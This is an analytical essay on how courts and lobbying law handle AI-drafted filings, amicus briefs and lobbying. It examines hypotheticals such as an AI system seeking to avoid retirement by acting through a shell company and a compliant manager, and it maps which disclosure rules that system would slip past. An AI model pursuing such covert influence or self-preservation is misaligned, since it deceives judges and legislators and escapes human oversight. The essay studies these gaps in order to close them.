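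Rule 11 is also slow. An opponent who asks for sanctions must first give the filer 21 days to withdraw the paper, and a chatbot can write many replacements in that time. Dela Torre herself filed a motion for Rule 11 sanctions against Nippon's lawyer. Nippon alleges that the motion was baseless and that she filed it without giving him the 21 days.

### Orders to disclose or check AI use

Shah and Levy write that most federal district courts now require attorneys to certify whether they used AI in a filing. From such a certification, a judge knows to check the citations but learns little about who is in charge. If asked, the Zhongs would say they used AI, and so would a man who had signed forty AI-written papers without reading them. The answer will become even less informative as AI becomes a normal part of writing.

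In November 2026 the Tenth Circuit, which covers Colorado and several neighbouring states, became the first federal appeals court to adopt a rule on AI in court filings, according to *In A First, 10th Circuit Addresses AI With New Rules* (Keckley, 2026). The rule requires human review of every filing prepared with AI. The version the court proposed in September also covered self-represented litigants, according to the National Law Review's *The Tenth Circuit Should Adopt Its AI Verification Rule, With Clearer Standards* (2026). Under that proposal, a person would have to confirm independently that each cited authority exists and each quotation is accurate, and also review the legal analysis.

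Under that proposal, submitting the paper would itself count as the certification, so the filer would not sign a separate statement. This saves paperwork, but a filer who only has to click "submit" may never learn that the rule exists. Having to type "I have read this document and checked every case" may make them hesitate. Either way, the court has to take the filer's word unless it calls the filer in and asks questions, as Judge Connolly did in the Delaware patent cases.

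In 2024, the Fifth Circuit rejected a rule similar to the Tenth Circuit's because existing duties already covered the problem, and Illinois advises against mandatory disclosure. Rule 11 and its equivalents do already require filers to check their filings, but the Tenth Circuit's rule is still useful because it tells people without legal training what a "reasonable inquiry" involves. However, someone who checks every citation can satisfy the rule even if an AI system chose the defendant, the claim and the remedy.

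### Limits on people who file too much

Courts can also restrict a person who keeps filing meritless papers, usually called a vexatious litigant. *Disbarred attorney 'flooded' court with AI filings, panel says* (Hill, 2026) reports that in November 2026 a Florida appeals court barred a disbarred lawyer from representing himself in his case after he allegedly "flooded" the trial court with documents, many written by AI. Such orders are becoming more common. Law360 Pulse reports that California has already added more than twice as many people to its list of vexatious litigants in 2026 as it did in 2022. Additions have nearly tripled in Texas and risen tenfold in Florida, though Florida widened its definition last year.

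A judge can apply this control by counting the papers and seeing that they have no merit, without anyone having to prove who wrote them. That makes it the best of these remedies for a case like Dela Torre's. However, it works only after the damage is done, and it applies to a named person. An AI system trying to pressure a company could encourage a thousand users to file one plausible complaint each, and none of them would be vexatious. Judges across the country would each see an ordinary plaintiff with a grievance.

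There is no evidence that this has happened. One possible sign would be a series of complaints in which people with no connection to each other use the same unusual legal theory. Shah and Levy plan to study whether cases are becoming more alike, but similarity would be weak evidence because people who ask the same chatbot similar questions will get similar answers.

### Practising law without a licence

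Laws against the unauthorised practice of law come closest to acting on the AI system itself, because they apply to whoever gives the advice, while the other controls apply to the person who signs. They generally let people represent themselves but prohibit unlicensed people from advising or representing others. Kalish describes an 1841 case, *Robb v. Smith*, in which the Illinois Supreme Court rejected a brief because the plaintiff's unlicensed agent had signed it. A chatbot's user avoids that problem by signing personally.

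Kalish thinks a friend who gave Dela Torre the same help as ChatGPT would clearly have broken the law. The law is harder to apply to ChatGPT because Illinois bars any "person" from practising law without a licence, and a program is not a person. Daily Journal's *ChatGPT on trial* adds that a program cannot join a bar, face discipline or sign a pleading, which is why Nippon sued the company behind ChatGPT.

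ChatGPT is not a legal person, but that does not settle the matter, because OpenAI is one. If ChatGPT is an instrument, the court has to decide who was using it. OpenAI says Dela Torre was using it to represent herself, much as she might have used a typewriter, while Nippon says OpenAI was using it to give legal advice to a customer. Both descriptions fit the facts, and courts have rarely had to choose between them because earlier writing tools couldn't give legal advice or suggest firing a lawyer.

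Nippon may have made its task harder by relying on the wrong statute. Illinois also has a 1917 law that forbids corporations to provide legal services. Kalish considers it the obvious fit, but Nippon did not use it. If Nippon loses, the larger question might therefore remain open.

Some commentators would prefer to change the product. In Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* (2026), Eran Kahana argues that the failure was in the design, and that a system should have a built-in limit separating legal information from legal practice. OpenAI changed its terms in October 2025 to prohibit users from seeking tailored legal advice, according to Nippon. But terms of use bind the customer and do not stop the chatbot from answering. A chatbot that refused would protect the courts from some bad lawsuits, but it would also turn away people like the Zhongs.

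When Nippon sued, a bill was advancing in New York's state legislature that would bar chatbots from posing as licensed professionals and let affected users sue, according to *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT*. The ban would help people whom a chatbot had deceived about its credentials, but it would do little about a case like Dela Torre's. Nippon does not allege that ChatGPT claimed to be a lawyer, and Dela Torre described it in court as a tool for people without one.

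Any rule aimed at providers also works only if a provider is running the model. Developers of open-weight models publish them for others to run, so anyone can download one and use it at home to draft a complaint. A court could order OpenAI to stop giving legal advice in Illinois, but if a litigant used a downloaded model, the litigant would be the only person the court could easily reach.

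## Friend-of-the-court briefs

An *amicus curiae*, or "friend of the court", is an outsider to a case who files a written argument, called an amicus brief, to advise the judges. Unlike a person filing a complaint, an amicus doesn't need a dispute of their own. In 2026, for instance, 37 engineers, researchers and other staff at Google and OpenAI filed a brief supporting a competitor, Anthropic, in its suit against the federal government for labelling it a supply-chain risk. They did not have to show that the label had hurt them. Gizmodo's *Google and OpenAI Just Filed a Legal Brief in Support of Anthropic* reports that the group included Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean.

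An AI system trying to avoid retirement would struggle to find a plaintiff with the right injury, which is the hardest part of going to court. Its proxy could instead wait for somebody else's case to raise a useful question and file an amicus brief. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Appellate Rules* (Eid, 2026) includes a draft rule on who may join an appeal as a party. The draft would bar outsiders who care only about the precedent and steer them to amicus briefs.

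Precedent also makes the briefs worth writing. A federal appeals court's published ruling binds the trial courts in its region, and the Supreme Court's rulings on federal law bind every American court. In a lawsuit over a 14-year-old's suicide, the chatbot company Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment protects its chatbot's output as speech. TLPC, a technology law clinic at the University of Colorado, filed an amicus brief against dismissing the case. The case was in a trial court, whose rulings bind no other court, but if an appeals court accepted the company's argument, its ruling would protect many other chatbots too.

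### Who may file

In the Supreme Court, an amicus brief must come from a lawyer admitted to practise there, who since 2023 has not needed permission to file it. In the federal courts of appeals, the federal government and the states may file freely, but anyone else needs the consent of all the parties or the court's permission. A 2024 draft amendment would have removed the consent option, according to AAJ's *Proposed Amendments to Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 29* (2024), an information sheet from a trial lawyers' association. The rule-makers restored that option after public comments, as the Advisory Committee on Appellate Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025) explains.

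The main obstacle for an AI system is finding a lawyer. A chatbot's user can sign a complaint personally but can't file a Supreme Court amicus brief without a lawyer, and an organisation needs one in the appeals courts too. The rule-makers are proposing to let more people without lawyers file electronically, but according to their note on the proposal, this right would not extend to nonlawyers who aren't parties to the case. Courts are therefore less likely to face a flood of chatbot-written amicus briefs than of chatbot-written motions.

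### Whether the briefs change results

Lawyers evidently think the briefs are worth filing. *A Friend of a Friend*, a Georgetown law article, reports that more than 900 were filed in the Supreme Court in 2020, over twice as many as in 1995, and that the Court increasingly cites them. But judges can cite a brief to support a conclusion they had already reached, so citations are weak evidence of influence.

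Bunting and Stein, whose study ProMarket described in 2024, looked instead at results, using amicus briefs they collected by hand from business-law cases in the state courts of New York, California, Delaware, Texas and Nevada between 2005 and 2022. Lobbying groups, including both trade associations and public-interest groups, filed 761 of the 1,137 briefs. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce alone filed 77. Cases with a lobbying group's brief ended favourably 55.9% of the time (332 of 594), compared with 49.5% (148 of 299) for cases with briefs from other filers, such as companies, professors and government agencies.

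That gap is small. Going by the raw counts, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 7% of the time if lobbying groups had no advantage, though Bunting and Stein report that a regression found the difference statistically significant. More importantly, they compared one kind of amicus with another, not cases with and without an amicus, so the study can't show whether filing a brief helps. Lobbying groups may choose cases they expect to win, or support parties with better lawyers. Bunting and Stein accept that the gap probably has several causes, and suggest that one is the expertise these groups have built up through practice.

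An AI system could probably match that expertise, but it would lack the Chamber of Commerce's name, from which a judge can infer that large companies care about the outcome. Judge Paul Watford said at a committee meeting that he wanted to know how closely an amicus was tied to a party to decide "how much weight to give to the brief" (Reuters, *Judiciary panel weighs expanding disclosure rule for amicus filers*). An unknown group would have to rely on its arguments or borrow a better-known name.

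### What an amicus must disclose

Supreme Court Rule 37.6, reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Supreme Court Rule 37*, requires an amicus to disclose in the brief's first footnote whether a party's lawyer wrote any of the brief, and whether a party or its lawyer gave money intended to pay for it. The amicus must also name anyone else who gave such money, except its own members and lawyer. Most groups can use a stock sentence reporting no such authorship or contributions. *Submit A Request For Amicus Support*, from the intellectual property lawyers' group IPLAC, includes the one that IPLAC uses in its briefs.

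Federal Appellate Rule 29 requires much the same in the courts of appeals. Massachusetts has had a similar rule since 2019. The Boston Bar Association's *Party Funded Amicus Briefs in Massachusetts* explains that the rule arose from concern that a party could use a friendly group to file what is really its own second brief. These rules therefore focus on the parties and on money.

Rule 29 was due to change on December 1, 2026, but did not. A bill in Congress to expose hidden funders of amicus briefs prompted rule-makers to begin work on the change in 2021. They first considered requiring disclosure when a party supplied at least 25% of a group's annual revenue, but rejected that in April 2025, according to The Law Reporters' *US Judicial Panel Drops Donor Disclosure Provision in Amicus Brief Disclosure Rule*. The Judicial Conference, the federal courts' policy-making body, approved a narrower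 version that September and sent it to the Supreme Court.

The Conference's executive committee then objected to a provision that would have required a group to name any member who had joined within the past 12 months and given more than $100 towards the brief. Dever and Eid withdrew the whole package on March 10 (*Request to Withdraw Proposed Amendments to Appellate Rules 29 and 32*, 2026). The advisory committee deleted the provision in April by five votes to one, with one abstention. The committee above it unanimously approved the revised version in June, according to Bloomberg Law's *Revised Amicus Disclosure Rule Advanced by Judicial Committee* (2026).

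In September the Committee on Rules of Practice and Procedure (2026) recommended that the Judicial Conference approve the new version of Rule 29 and send it to the Supreme Court, which must adopt it and pass it to Congress. The new version is now in the same package as a change to Rule 15, which U.S. Courts' *Pending Rules and Forms Amendments* projects will take effect on December 1, 2027, so Rule 29 is unlikely to change before then.

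The revised rule would be looser than the present one in one respect. An amicus must now name any nonmember who gives money for a brief, however little, whereas the new threshold would be $100, partly to make crowdfunding easier. In other respects it would be stricter:

- An amicus would have to describe its history and experience, and explain how its perspective helps the court.
- An amicus less than 12 months old would have to give the date of its creation.
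- An amicus would have to disclose whether the parties or their lawyers own or control most of it.
- A party that knew an amicus had hidden the party's own role would have to reveal it.

### A brief from a shell company

Suppose the cold-storage company's challenge to the generator limits reaches a federal court of appeals. An AI system writes an amicus brief against the limits, though nobody has asked it to take a position on generators. The brief is filed in the name of Cold Chain Alliance LLC, a three-week-old company whose only human manager approves whatever the system proposes. The company pays a lawyer $8,000 to check and sign it.

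The lawyer could truthfully include the standard footnote, because no party wrote the brief or paid for it and the company used its own money. By signing, the lawyer vouches for the contents of the brief but doesn't vouch for where the idea came from.

| Fact | Disclosed under Rule 37.6 and the present Rule 29? | Disclosed under the revised Rule 29? |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system wrote the brief | No | No |
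| The manager approves whatever the system proposes | No | No |
| The company is three weeks old | No | Yes |
| The company paid for its own brief | No | No |
| A nonmember gave the company money for the brief | Yes, whatever the amount | Yes, if over $100 |
| A member gave the company money for the brief | No | No |
| A party to the case controls the company | Usually only if the party also wrote or paid for the brief | Yes |

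The creation date would be the most useful addition. According to the committee's note, it could reveal that a group was set up for one case, and judges might then discount the group's views. But a founder could avoid the requirement by buying a shelf company more than a year old. The company would still have to describe its history and experience, and its lawyer might find it hard to honestly present an empty company as impressive.

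The company could also pay for a brief in the name of an established trade association. If the company were not a member, the brief would have to name it, but a judge would learn only the name of an obscure LLC. If it joined the association first, its payment could stay private. And if the system gave the association a finished draft, there might be no payment to disclose, because the rules cover gifts of money but not of writing. The association's board might read the draft, agree with it and file it. That would be hard to object to, since the board would have made the argument its own, but the judges would not know that an AI system had come up with it.

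The rules are also unclear about a system that works for one of the parties. The cold-storage company's lawyers might use the same AI system for their own brief, and it might write the amicus brief without their knowledge. On the view that software is an instrument of its user, a party's lawyers would arguably have written the amicus brief. But they could not disclose what they did not know, and the revised rule would require a party to correct an omission only if the party knew of it.

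Court orders on AI use would add little here. The orders that Ehrlich (2025) describes require lawyers to disclose their AI tools, so judges would learn that the lawyer had used AI, but not that an AI system had decided to file the brief.

### Briefs written by AI

No court appears to have ruled on an amicus brief openly written by AI or filed in an AI system's name. Rule 29 does not define who can be an amicus, so a judge who received a brief in a system's name would have to decide whether software qualifies. Undisclosed AI-written briefs may well be common, since neither Rule 29 nor Rule 37.6 requires lawyers to disclose that AI wrote a brief.

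Judges have noticed AI drafting in parties' briefs, usually because somebody was careless. In *United States v. Farris*, a drug-trafficking appeal that the Sixth Circuit decided in 2026, the first clue was the brief's file name, "CoCounsel Skill Results". CoCounsel is an AI product from the legal research service Westlaw. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The First Tell Was the File Name of the Principal Brief* (2026) reports that the judges then found three quotations that did not appear in the cited sources, and a case described as reversing a decision it had upheld. The lawyer admitted that a staff member had used CoCounsel to write the first draft, which he had then worked on for six hours.

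A Montana public defender's motion included a chatbot's introduction, "Below is concise motion language you can drop into", followed by pages of unrelated text. The prosecutor asked the court to strike the filing because a local rule requires lawyers to disclose their use of generative AI, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Apparent AI-Related Glitch in Filing by Montana Public Defender, Recent Congressional Candidate* (2026). The defender's office said she had included the text by accident.

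At a hearing in December 2025, Pennsylvania judge Matthew Wolf listed the citation errors in a brief by lawyers working with the Thomas More Society, a conservative law firm, and asked, "Who wrote it?" The lawyer apologised, according to WPSU's *Judges are identifying suspected AI hallucinations in Pa. court cases* (2026). That brief came from a party to the case. Live questioning, which exposed the patent owners in Delaware, would rarely be possible with an amicus, because Rule 29 allows an amicus to take part in oral argument only with the court's permission.

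### The privacy objection

Opponents of wider disclosure argue that it burdens freedom of association. The National Taxpayers Union's *US Courts Withdraw Disastrous Donor Privacy Rule Change for Amicus Filers* predicts that naming donors would deter groups from filing and chill speech. People who support an unpopular cause may reasonably fear for their jobs or safety. The Supreme Court recognised that danger in 1958, when it ruled that Alabama could not force the NAACP to hand over its membership list. A Heritage Foundation memorandum adds that the rule-makers were trying to solve "a nonexistent problem".

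Another argument is that a brief's funders are irrelevant because judges should look only at its reasoning. The rule-makers reply that judges do sometimes consider who is speaking, and that money given for a particular brief creates a risk that the amicus is a paid mouthpiece. They also point out that donors to a group's general funds can stay anonymous, and that members can too, because a group speaks for its members. They add that naming members would be unfair to small groups, which have to collect money for each brief while larger ones pay from their budgets.

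This reply is strong for the present rule and for most of the revised one. It is a weaker defence of dropping the new-member provision, which was there because a funder could join a group and immediately pay for its brief. The committee's minutes record that concern and the opposite one, that some groups form in response to a pending case and would have had to name many of their members. Bloomberg Law's *Judicial Panel Trims Amicus Rule Change After Privacy Worries* reports that one committee member, Judge Carl Nichols, pointed to "the very negative reaction" to the provision and doubted that it addressed a known problem. But nothing in the brief reveals a funder who joins a group to stay anonymous, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence that this doesn't happen.

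One compromise would require disclosure only of new members that are companies. Cold Chain Alliance would have to be named if it joined a trade association to pay for a brief, but an individual who joined a civil rights group would not. Some opponents would still object because companies also have some rights of association, but the rule would protect the people with most to fear from disclosure.

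## Lobbying officials and drafting legislation

Anyone may write to a member of Congress about any bill at any time. The writer doesn't need an injury, a pending case or a lawyer, so most of the rules that would hinder an AI system's proxy in court don't apply. Getting the member's attention is harder, so companies and interest groups pay lobbyists who know the officials and can get meetings with them. Federal law requires many lobbyists to register and name their clients, but whether someone counts as a lobbyist depends partly on how they spend their working time, and software can now do much of a lobbyist's work in almost no human time.

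### What software can do, and what still takes a lobbyist

A lobbyist has to find the bills that matter to a client, choose a position on each, draft arguments or amendments, decide which officials to approach, contact them and follow up. In January 2023, Nay tested whether a language model could find the relevant bills. He gave the model a bill's title, summary and subjects, along with a company's description of its business from its annual report. He prompted it to output whether the bill might be relevant to the company, an explanation and a confidence rating.

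Nay scored the answers against 485 labelled pairs of bills and companies. Most bills don't matter to most companies, so a program that always answered "no" would have been right 70.9% of the time. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, then less than two months old, was right 75.1% of the time, which is about 20 more correct answers. Its predecessor, text-davinci-002, was right only 52.2% of the time, and that improvement between models was the more important result. Nay considered the newer model fairly well calibrated, which seems generous, because its stated confidence was above 90 out of 100 on 433 of the pairs and it was right on 79% of those.

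When the model classified a bill as relevant, it also wrote a letter to the bill's sponsor, signed as the company's general counsel. In 2023, its first letter for Alkermes, a drug company, warmly supported a bill to make Medicare negotiate drug prices. The model had not accounted for the company's interests, so Nay added an instruction explaining that the company wanted profits and disliked regulation, and that the letter should give broader reasons without revealing the profit motive. The second letter still supported the bill but included a request that the negotiators consider the costs of research, manufacturing and marketing.

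Today's models can read a whole bill and work out what position a company should take on it, which makes that decision easier to delegate. If the company delegates it without checking the result, humans control its lobbying only in name.

Recent evidence comes from legislators directing AI in their own work, not from repeats of Nay's test. The Economist (2026) describes a South Dakota legislator, Mr Roe, who runs first drafts of bills through the chatbot Grok to refine his ideas and check whether other states have passed similar laws. The state has about 60 staff to help its lawmakers with research and drafting, the fewest in the country. In Congress, a group of conservative House Republicans built the Byrd Bot to help them write budget provisions that comply with the Byrd Rule, which lets senators strike out provisions with no budgetary effect. Bloomberg Government's *House Conservatives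 Use ‘Byrd Bot’ AI Tool to Craft Budget Plan* (2026) reports that the group used it on a proposal for $1.6 trillion in spending and tax cuts.

Software can also suggest which officials to approach, since voting records, committee seats and campaign donations are public, and it can send e-mails and reminders. But it can't offer a legislator a long acquaintance, or a reputation that would suffer if its information turned out to be false. It also can't legally supply campaign money. Federal law forbids making a contribution in another person's name, so a human who donated someone else's money as their own would be committing an offence.

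The number of human lobbyists has grown even as these tools have spread. *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), a report for the advocacy group Public Citizen, puts the number of federal lobbyists at 13,699 in 2025, up from 11,530 in 2020. About a quarter of the 2025 lobbyists (3,570) worked on AI, data centres or autonomous vehicles at least once that year. Many of them had several clients, for a total of 6,110 lobbyist-client pairings.

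An AI system that can't get a meeting could therefore have its proxy hire someone who can. Cold Chain Alliance, the shell company in the amicus example, could retain an established lobbying firm as easily as it retained a lawyer. The firm would meet with officials and name Cold Chain Alliance as its client in public filings.

### Small changes with large effects

Lobbyists often want a few words changed in a bill that will pass anyway. The political scientist Amy McKay called such changes "microlegislation", meaning small proposed provisions that serve narrow interests, sometimes in ways that are hard to see. McKay studied 564 amendments to the Affordable Care Act that the Senate Finance Committee considered in 2009, along with the positions and campaign contributions of 866 lobbying groups. Some amendments came directly from lobbyists' comments, and contributions to committee members raised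 an amendment's chances of passing.

In Schneier on Security's *How AI Could Write Our Laws*, the data scientist Nathan Sanders and the security expert Bruce Schneier explain how AI could mass-produce these amendments. Their system has three parts:

1. A language model trained on past bills and amendments writes small changes to a legal text, and predicts whether a human reader would notice what each one does.
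2. An economic model estimates what each change would be worth to particular companies. This requires turning legal wording into financial quantities, which the essay considers the hardest technical problem.
3. A model of the relationships among legislators, donors and interest groups works out how to get the best change adopted, for example by estimating whether a contribution of a given size would change a vote.

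An AI system could generate millions of possible amendments and keep the few with the highest expected profit. Sanders and Schneier described its use for lobbying as hypothetical and expected that human lobbyists would still provide the access and the money. They concluded that it would mainly help people who already have influence.

The proposal seems to overrate the value of generating many amendments. A legislator has to offer each one, and a lobbyist with a hundred profitable ideas still has only a few legislators willing to sponsor them. AI would help more in places that lobbyists now neglect because the work costs too much, such as state legislatures and city councils. Sanders and Schneier also make this point, and add that winning a seat there can cost tens of thousands of dollars instead of millions, so a single donor matters more.

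Concealment is more worrying, and it has already happened without AI. A 2013 Massachusetts bill to restrict the commercial use of schoolchildren's data appealed to privacy advocates, but Microsoft's lobbyists were behind it and wanted to keep Google Docs out of classrooms. An AI system that can predict what readers will overlook could search every bill for ways to hide a purpose like this. If its human client had asked only for "favourable changes", perhaps nobody would know which ones it had found.

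### AI drafts in the House of Representatives

Most members of Congress don't write their own bills. The House Office of Legislative Counsel, a nonpartisan group of lawyers, turns their ideas into legal text. Politico's *AI slop is swamping a House office that drafts US laws* (August 2026) reported that AI-written proposals, many with errors, were straining the office. The report drew on interviews with eight current and former officials who had worked in or with the office.

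Both congressional staff and outside groups were sending AI-generated bills to congressional lawyers. One person who has advised staff on AI told Politico that the lawyers spend "more time trying to fix AI-drafted legislation" than they would need to start afresh, according to Townhall's *Congressional Lawyers Buried Under AI-Generated Legislation* (2026).

Some of the mistakes would change what a law does, and The Insider's *Сотрудники Конгресса США массово пишут законопроекты через ChatGPT и Claude*, a Russian account of Politico's report, gives several examples. A bill that defines "state" as one of the fifty states excludes the District of Columbia and Indian reservations from the programme it creates. Wade Ballou, who ran the office from 2016 to 2024, said that AI would miss the differences between a tax deduction, a tax credit, an exemption and a grant. Ari Hershowitz, a lawyer and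 technologist, warned that wrong references to existing statutes could put thousands of errors into federal law.

The definition of "state" is accidental microlegislation, since a few ordinary-looking words determine who gets the money. A lawyer who found it in a draft could correct it but couldn't tell whether the chatbot had made an error or someone had wanted that result. Lawyers also have less time to find such wording when they have more drafts to repair.

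It is less clear how much of the strain comes from AI. The office received 5,623 requests in the first 60 days of the present Congress, 72% more than two years earlier. But that Congress began in January 2025, well before the summer of 2026, and the figure doesn't separate AI drafts from other requests. The office was already busy in the previous Congress, when its 61 lawyers and 19 support staff drafted more than 30,000 bills, almost three times as many as members introduced. TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* (2026) describes the problem as part of a much longer decline in Congress's ability to make policy. The interviews are better evidence than the totals, because the people who correct the drafts can see what is wrong with them.

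No bill that either chamber has voted on has turned out to be entirely AI-written, according to The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws*. This is only modestly reassuring, because staff seldom admit to using AI and a single AI-written clause can matter a great deal. As The Insider points out, delays at the House drafting office might also lead members to introduce AI-generated bills without first sending them to its lawyers.

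Daniel Schuman, who runs a nonprofit that helps modernise government technology, told Politico that AI is "not capable of drafting legislation that you would want to enact into law". The reports support only the narrower conclusion that staff and outside groups are submitting bad drafts. A better model with access to the current statutes would make fewer mistakes, but lawyers would then have fewer reasons to re-examine a clause. The office itself can't use the commercial AI tools that lobbyists and members use, but it has set up a working group on AI, which is starting with legal research.

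### What the Lobbying Disclosure Act counts

The main federal law on lobbying is the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995. It requires registration with the House and the Senate, followed by quarterly reports on who paid, how much, and which issues and bills were involved. Four definitions determine whom it covers:

- A **client** is a person or entity that pays someone else to lobby on its behalf. A company whose own employees lobby for it is its own client.
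- A **lobbying contact** is a spoken or written communication, including an e-mail, made on a client's behalf to a covered official about legislation, regulations, federal programmes or certain nominations. Covered officials include members of Congress, their staff and senior people in the executive branch. Testimony to a committee and answers to an official's specific request for information are among the exceptions.
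- **Lobbying activities** are lobbying contacts and the work that supports them, such as research and planning.
- A **lobbyist** is an individual whose paid services to a client include more than one lobbying contact, unless lobbying activities take up less than 20% of the time that the individual spends on that client's services over three months.

Registration also depends on money thresholds, which rise with inflation every four years. Since January 2025, a lobbying firm has not had to register for a client that pays it $3,500 or less for lobbying in a quarter. An organisation that lobbies through its own employees is exempt if it spends $16,000 or less on lobbying in a quarter.

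An AI system can't be a lobbyist because it is not an individual, and it can't be a client because it is neither a person nor an entity. The act therefore requires registration only if at least one of the people involved is a lobbyist.

### Four thousand e-mails and 5% of a consultant's time

Suppose Congress is considering a bill on diesel generators. The cold-storage company hires a self-employed consultant, who spends 25 of her 500 working hours that quarter, or 5%, on the company. Her software writes 4,000 e-mails asking for the two-year delay and sends them to congressional offices.

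The 20% test is based on her time for this client, so the 5% figure, which is a share of all her working time, doesn't settle whether she is a lobbyist. If she spends all 25 hours planning the campaign and supervising the software, lobbying makes up 100% of her services to the company. If she instead spends 21 of those hours on building permits and 4 on the campaign, lobbying makes up 16%, and she isn't a lobbyist.

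In the second version, writing the 4,000 e-mails without the software would take 200 hours, at three minutes each. With 21 hours spent on permit work, lobbying would then make up about 90% of her time for the company.

| Who does the work | Lobbying time as a share of time for the client | Must anyone register? |
|---|---|---|
| Consultant who works only on the campaign, with software | 25 of 25 hours (100%) | Yes, if the e-mails count as her contacts and she earns over $3,500 for lobbying |
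| Consultant who mostly handles permits, with software | 4 of 25 hours (16%) | No |
| Consultant who handles permits and writes every e-mail herself | 200 of 221 hours (about 90%) | Yes, if she earns over $3,500 for lobbying |
| The company's own employee, with software | 25 of 500 hours (5%) | No, unless another employee is a lobbyist |

An employee who puts in the same 25 hours as a consultant is classified differently, because an employee works for only one client. The company could spend $60,000 on the software, well above the $16,000 threshold, and still not have to register if none of its employees was a lobbyist.

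The law is also unclear about the case in the first row. If the e-mails carry the company's name and the consultant never contacts an office herself, she could argue that she only did supporting work and made no lobbying contacts. If software is instead treated as an instrument of its user, the e-mails are hers as much as if she had typed them. The second reading seems better, since the act covers electronic communications, but no court appears to have decided the question.

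The result in each row is the same whether the company or its software chose to ask for the delay. When registration is required, the form must name the client and any other organisation that contributes more than $5,000 a quarter to the lobbying and helps plan or control it. The form would not have to name an AI system that planned everything, because an AI system is not an organisation.

### Foreign agents and the European register

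The Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938 comes closer to a test of who is in charge. It applies to someone who engages in political activities in the United States at the "order, request, or under the direction or control" of a foreign principal, such as a foreign government, company or individual. It sets no minimum amount of time or money. If the cold-storage company had a foreign parent that asked for the campaign, the consultant with 4 hours of lobbying could fall under this act but not the Lobbying Disclosure Act. The foreign agents act has exemptions, including one for people who represent foreign private interests and register under the Lobbying Disclosure Act instead.

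An AI system can't be a foreign principal under the Foreign Agents Registration Act, wherever its servers are. If a foreign company used the system to instruct an American, the company would be the principal. If the system pursued an aim nobody had given it, an American who followed its requests would have no principal to name. Enforcement also weakened in February 2025, when the Justice Department limited criminal charges under the act to conduct resembling traditional espionage.

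The European Union's Transparency Register is better suited to the case of the 4,000 e-mails. Under a 2021 agreement among the European Parliament, the Council and the Commission, it covers activities meant to influence EU policy or legislation, including preparing position papers and amendments. It registers organisations and self-employed people, even if nobody spends a fifth of their time on lobbying. A company that used software to e-mail members of the European Parliament would therefore be carrying out a covered activity even if its staff spent only minutes on it.

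But the register enforces its rules by restricting access. Organisations must register before they can, for example, meet commissioners or get long-term passes to the Parliament. They can send e-mails without registering, so a company that only wanted to do that would lose little by staying off the register. Like the American laws, the register identifies the organisation behind a message but doesn't show whether a human there chose the position.

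### The clause that California dropped

In 2026, California nearly excluded AI systems from the definition of "person" in its lobbying law. Senate Bill 1159 is mainly about public comments and records requests, and the Los Angeles Times' *California lawmakers crack down on AI used in public comment* (2026) reports that lawmakers passed it after a disputed e-mail campaign against an air-pollution rule. As introduced, the bill also covered the Political Reform Act of 1974, which regulates lobbying and campaign finance. In that version, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1159* (2026), "person" in each of the listed laws would not include AI systems, autonomous agents, robots or "other nonhuman entities".

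That last phrase caused trouble because companies are also nonhuman entities. In *Legislative Update*, an April 30 memo to the state commission that enforces the Political Reform Act, Nakano (2026) pointed out that the act defines "person" to include businesses, committees and other organisations. The memo advised that the bill probably needed amending to avoid accidentally changing those organisations' duties. The version that the Senate passed by 38 votes to none still amended the act's definition, according to BillTrack50 (2026). By June 9 the bill no longer included the Political Reform Act, and neither did the final version, which the governor signed on September 30.

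The June analysis, California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026), doesn't explain the change. Nakano's warning is the most likely reason, but it can't fully explain the change, because legislators could have kept the lobbying clause and deleted only the troublesome phrase. They did that for most of the other laws in the bill. GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026) reproduces the enacted text, in which the phrase remains in the section on public records, just below a definition of "person" that includes corporations.

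The Political Reform Act is also harder to amend than an ordinary statute, because voters passed it. According to CalMatters, two-thirds of each house must agree to an amendment, the change must further the act's purposes, and the commission must receive the final text at least 8 or 12 days before passage. The bill clearly had enough votes, but the other conditions gave its author a reason to drop a clause that would have achieved little anyway. The act's definition of "person" already lists only individuals, companies and other groups of people, and a company that lobbied with AI would still have been a person.

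Dropping the clause did not make AI systems persons under California's lobbying law. The enacted bill states that it should not be read to imply that they are persons under any other law.

Legislators changed the Political Reform Act in another way that year. The act already barred lobbyists and lobbying firms from astroturfing, which means making a paid campaign look like spontaneous public opinion, and from sending officials messages in the name of an invented person or a real person who hasn't consented. A bill signed on July 13 extended both bans to companies and groups that employ lobbyists, according to Nakano's August *Legislative Update* (2026). The bans restrict the use of other people's names more than the dropped clause would have, since they apply whether a person or a program wrote the message, but they don't cover a proxy who agrees to the use of their name.

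### Whether disclosure law needs to change

Sanders and Schneier want lobbyists to publish, within a few days, a short summary of what they asked officials for and why they think it serves the public. They also want legislators to vote on fewer enormous bills under deadline, because provisions are easiest to hide in them. Neither change is specific to AI, which they consider an advantage because human lobbyists use the same tricks. State laws have much room for improvement, since nine states did not require lobbyists to report their pay at the time of their essay.

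The main objection to writing AI into lobbying law is that the law already covers human clients who pay for lobbying. In *United States v. Harriss* (1954), the Supreme Court upheld an earlier lobbying law because Congress was entitled to know who was being hired, who was paying and how much. A company that hires a lobbying firm must appear in the firm's filings whether or not the firm uses AI. On this view, a special rule for AI would add paperwork without giving the public new information about who is paying.

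The objection holds for most lobbying today, because large companies already employ registered lobbyists and the software works alongside them. It does not hold for the cases in the second and fourth rows of the table, where a client pays but nobody has to register. Congress could close this gap without mentioning AI by requiring an organisation to register once its lobbying spending passes the threshold, even if no individual meets the 20% test. Software fees would count toward that spending like any other cost. A small charity that bought an e-mail tool might also have to register, so the threshold would have to be high enough to exempt it.

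Such a rule would identify the company but not where its position came from. If a form required the name of the person who chose the position, a manager who had approved it without reading it could truthfully sign. Asking whether the lobbyist used AI would be as uninformative as it is for court filings.

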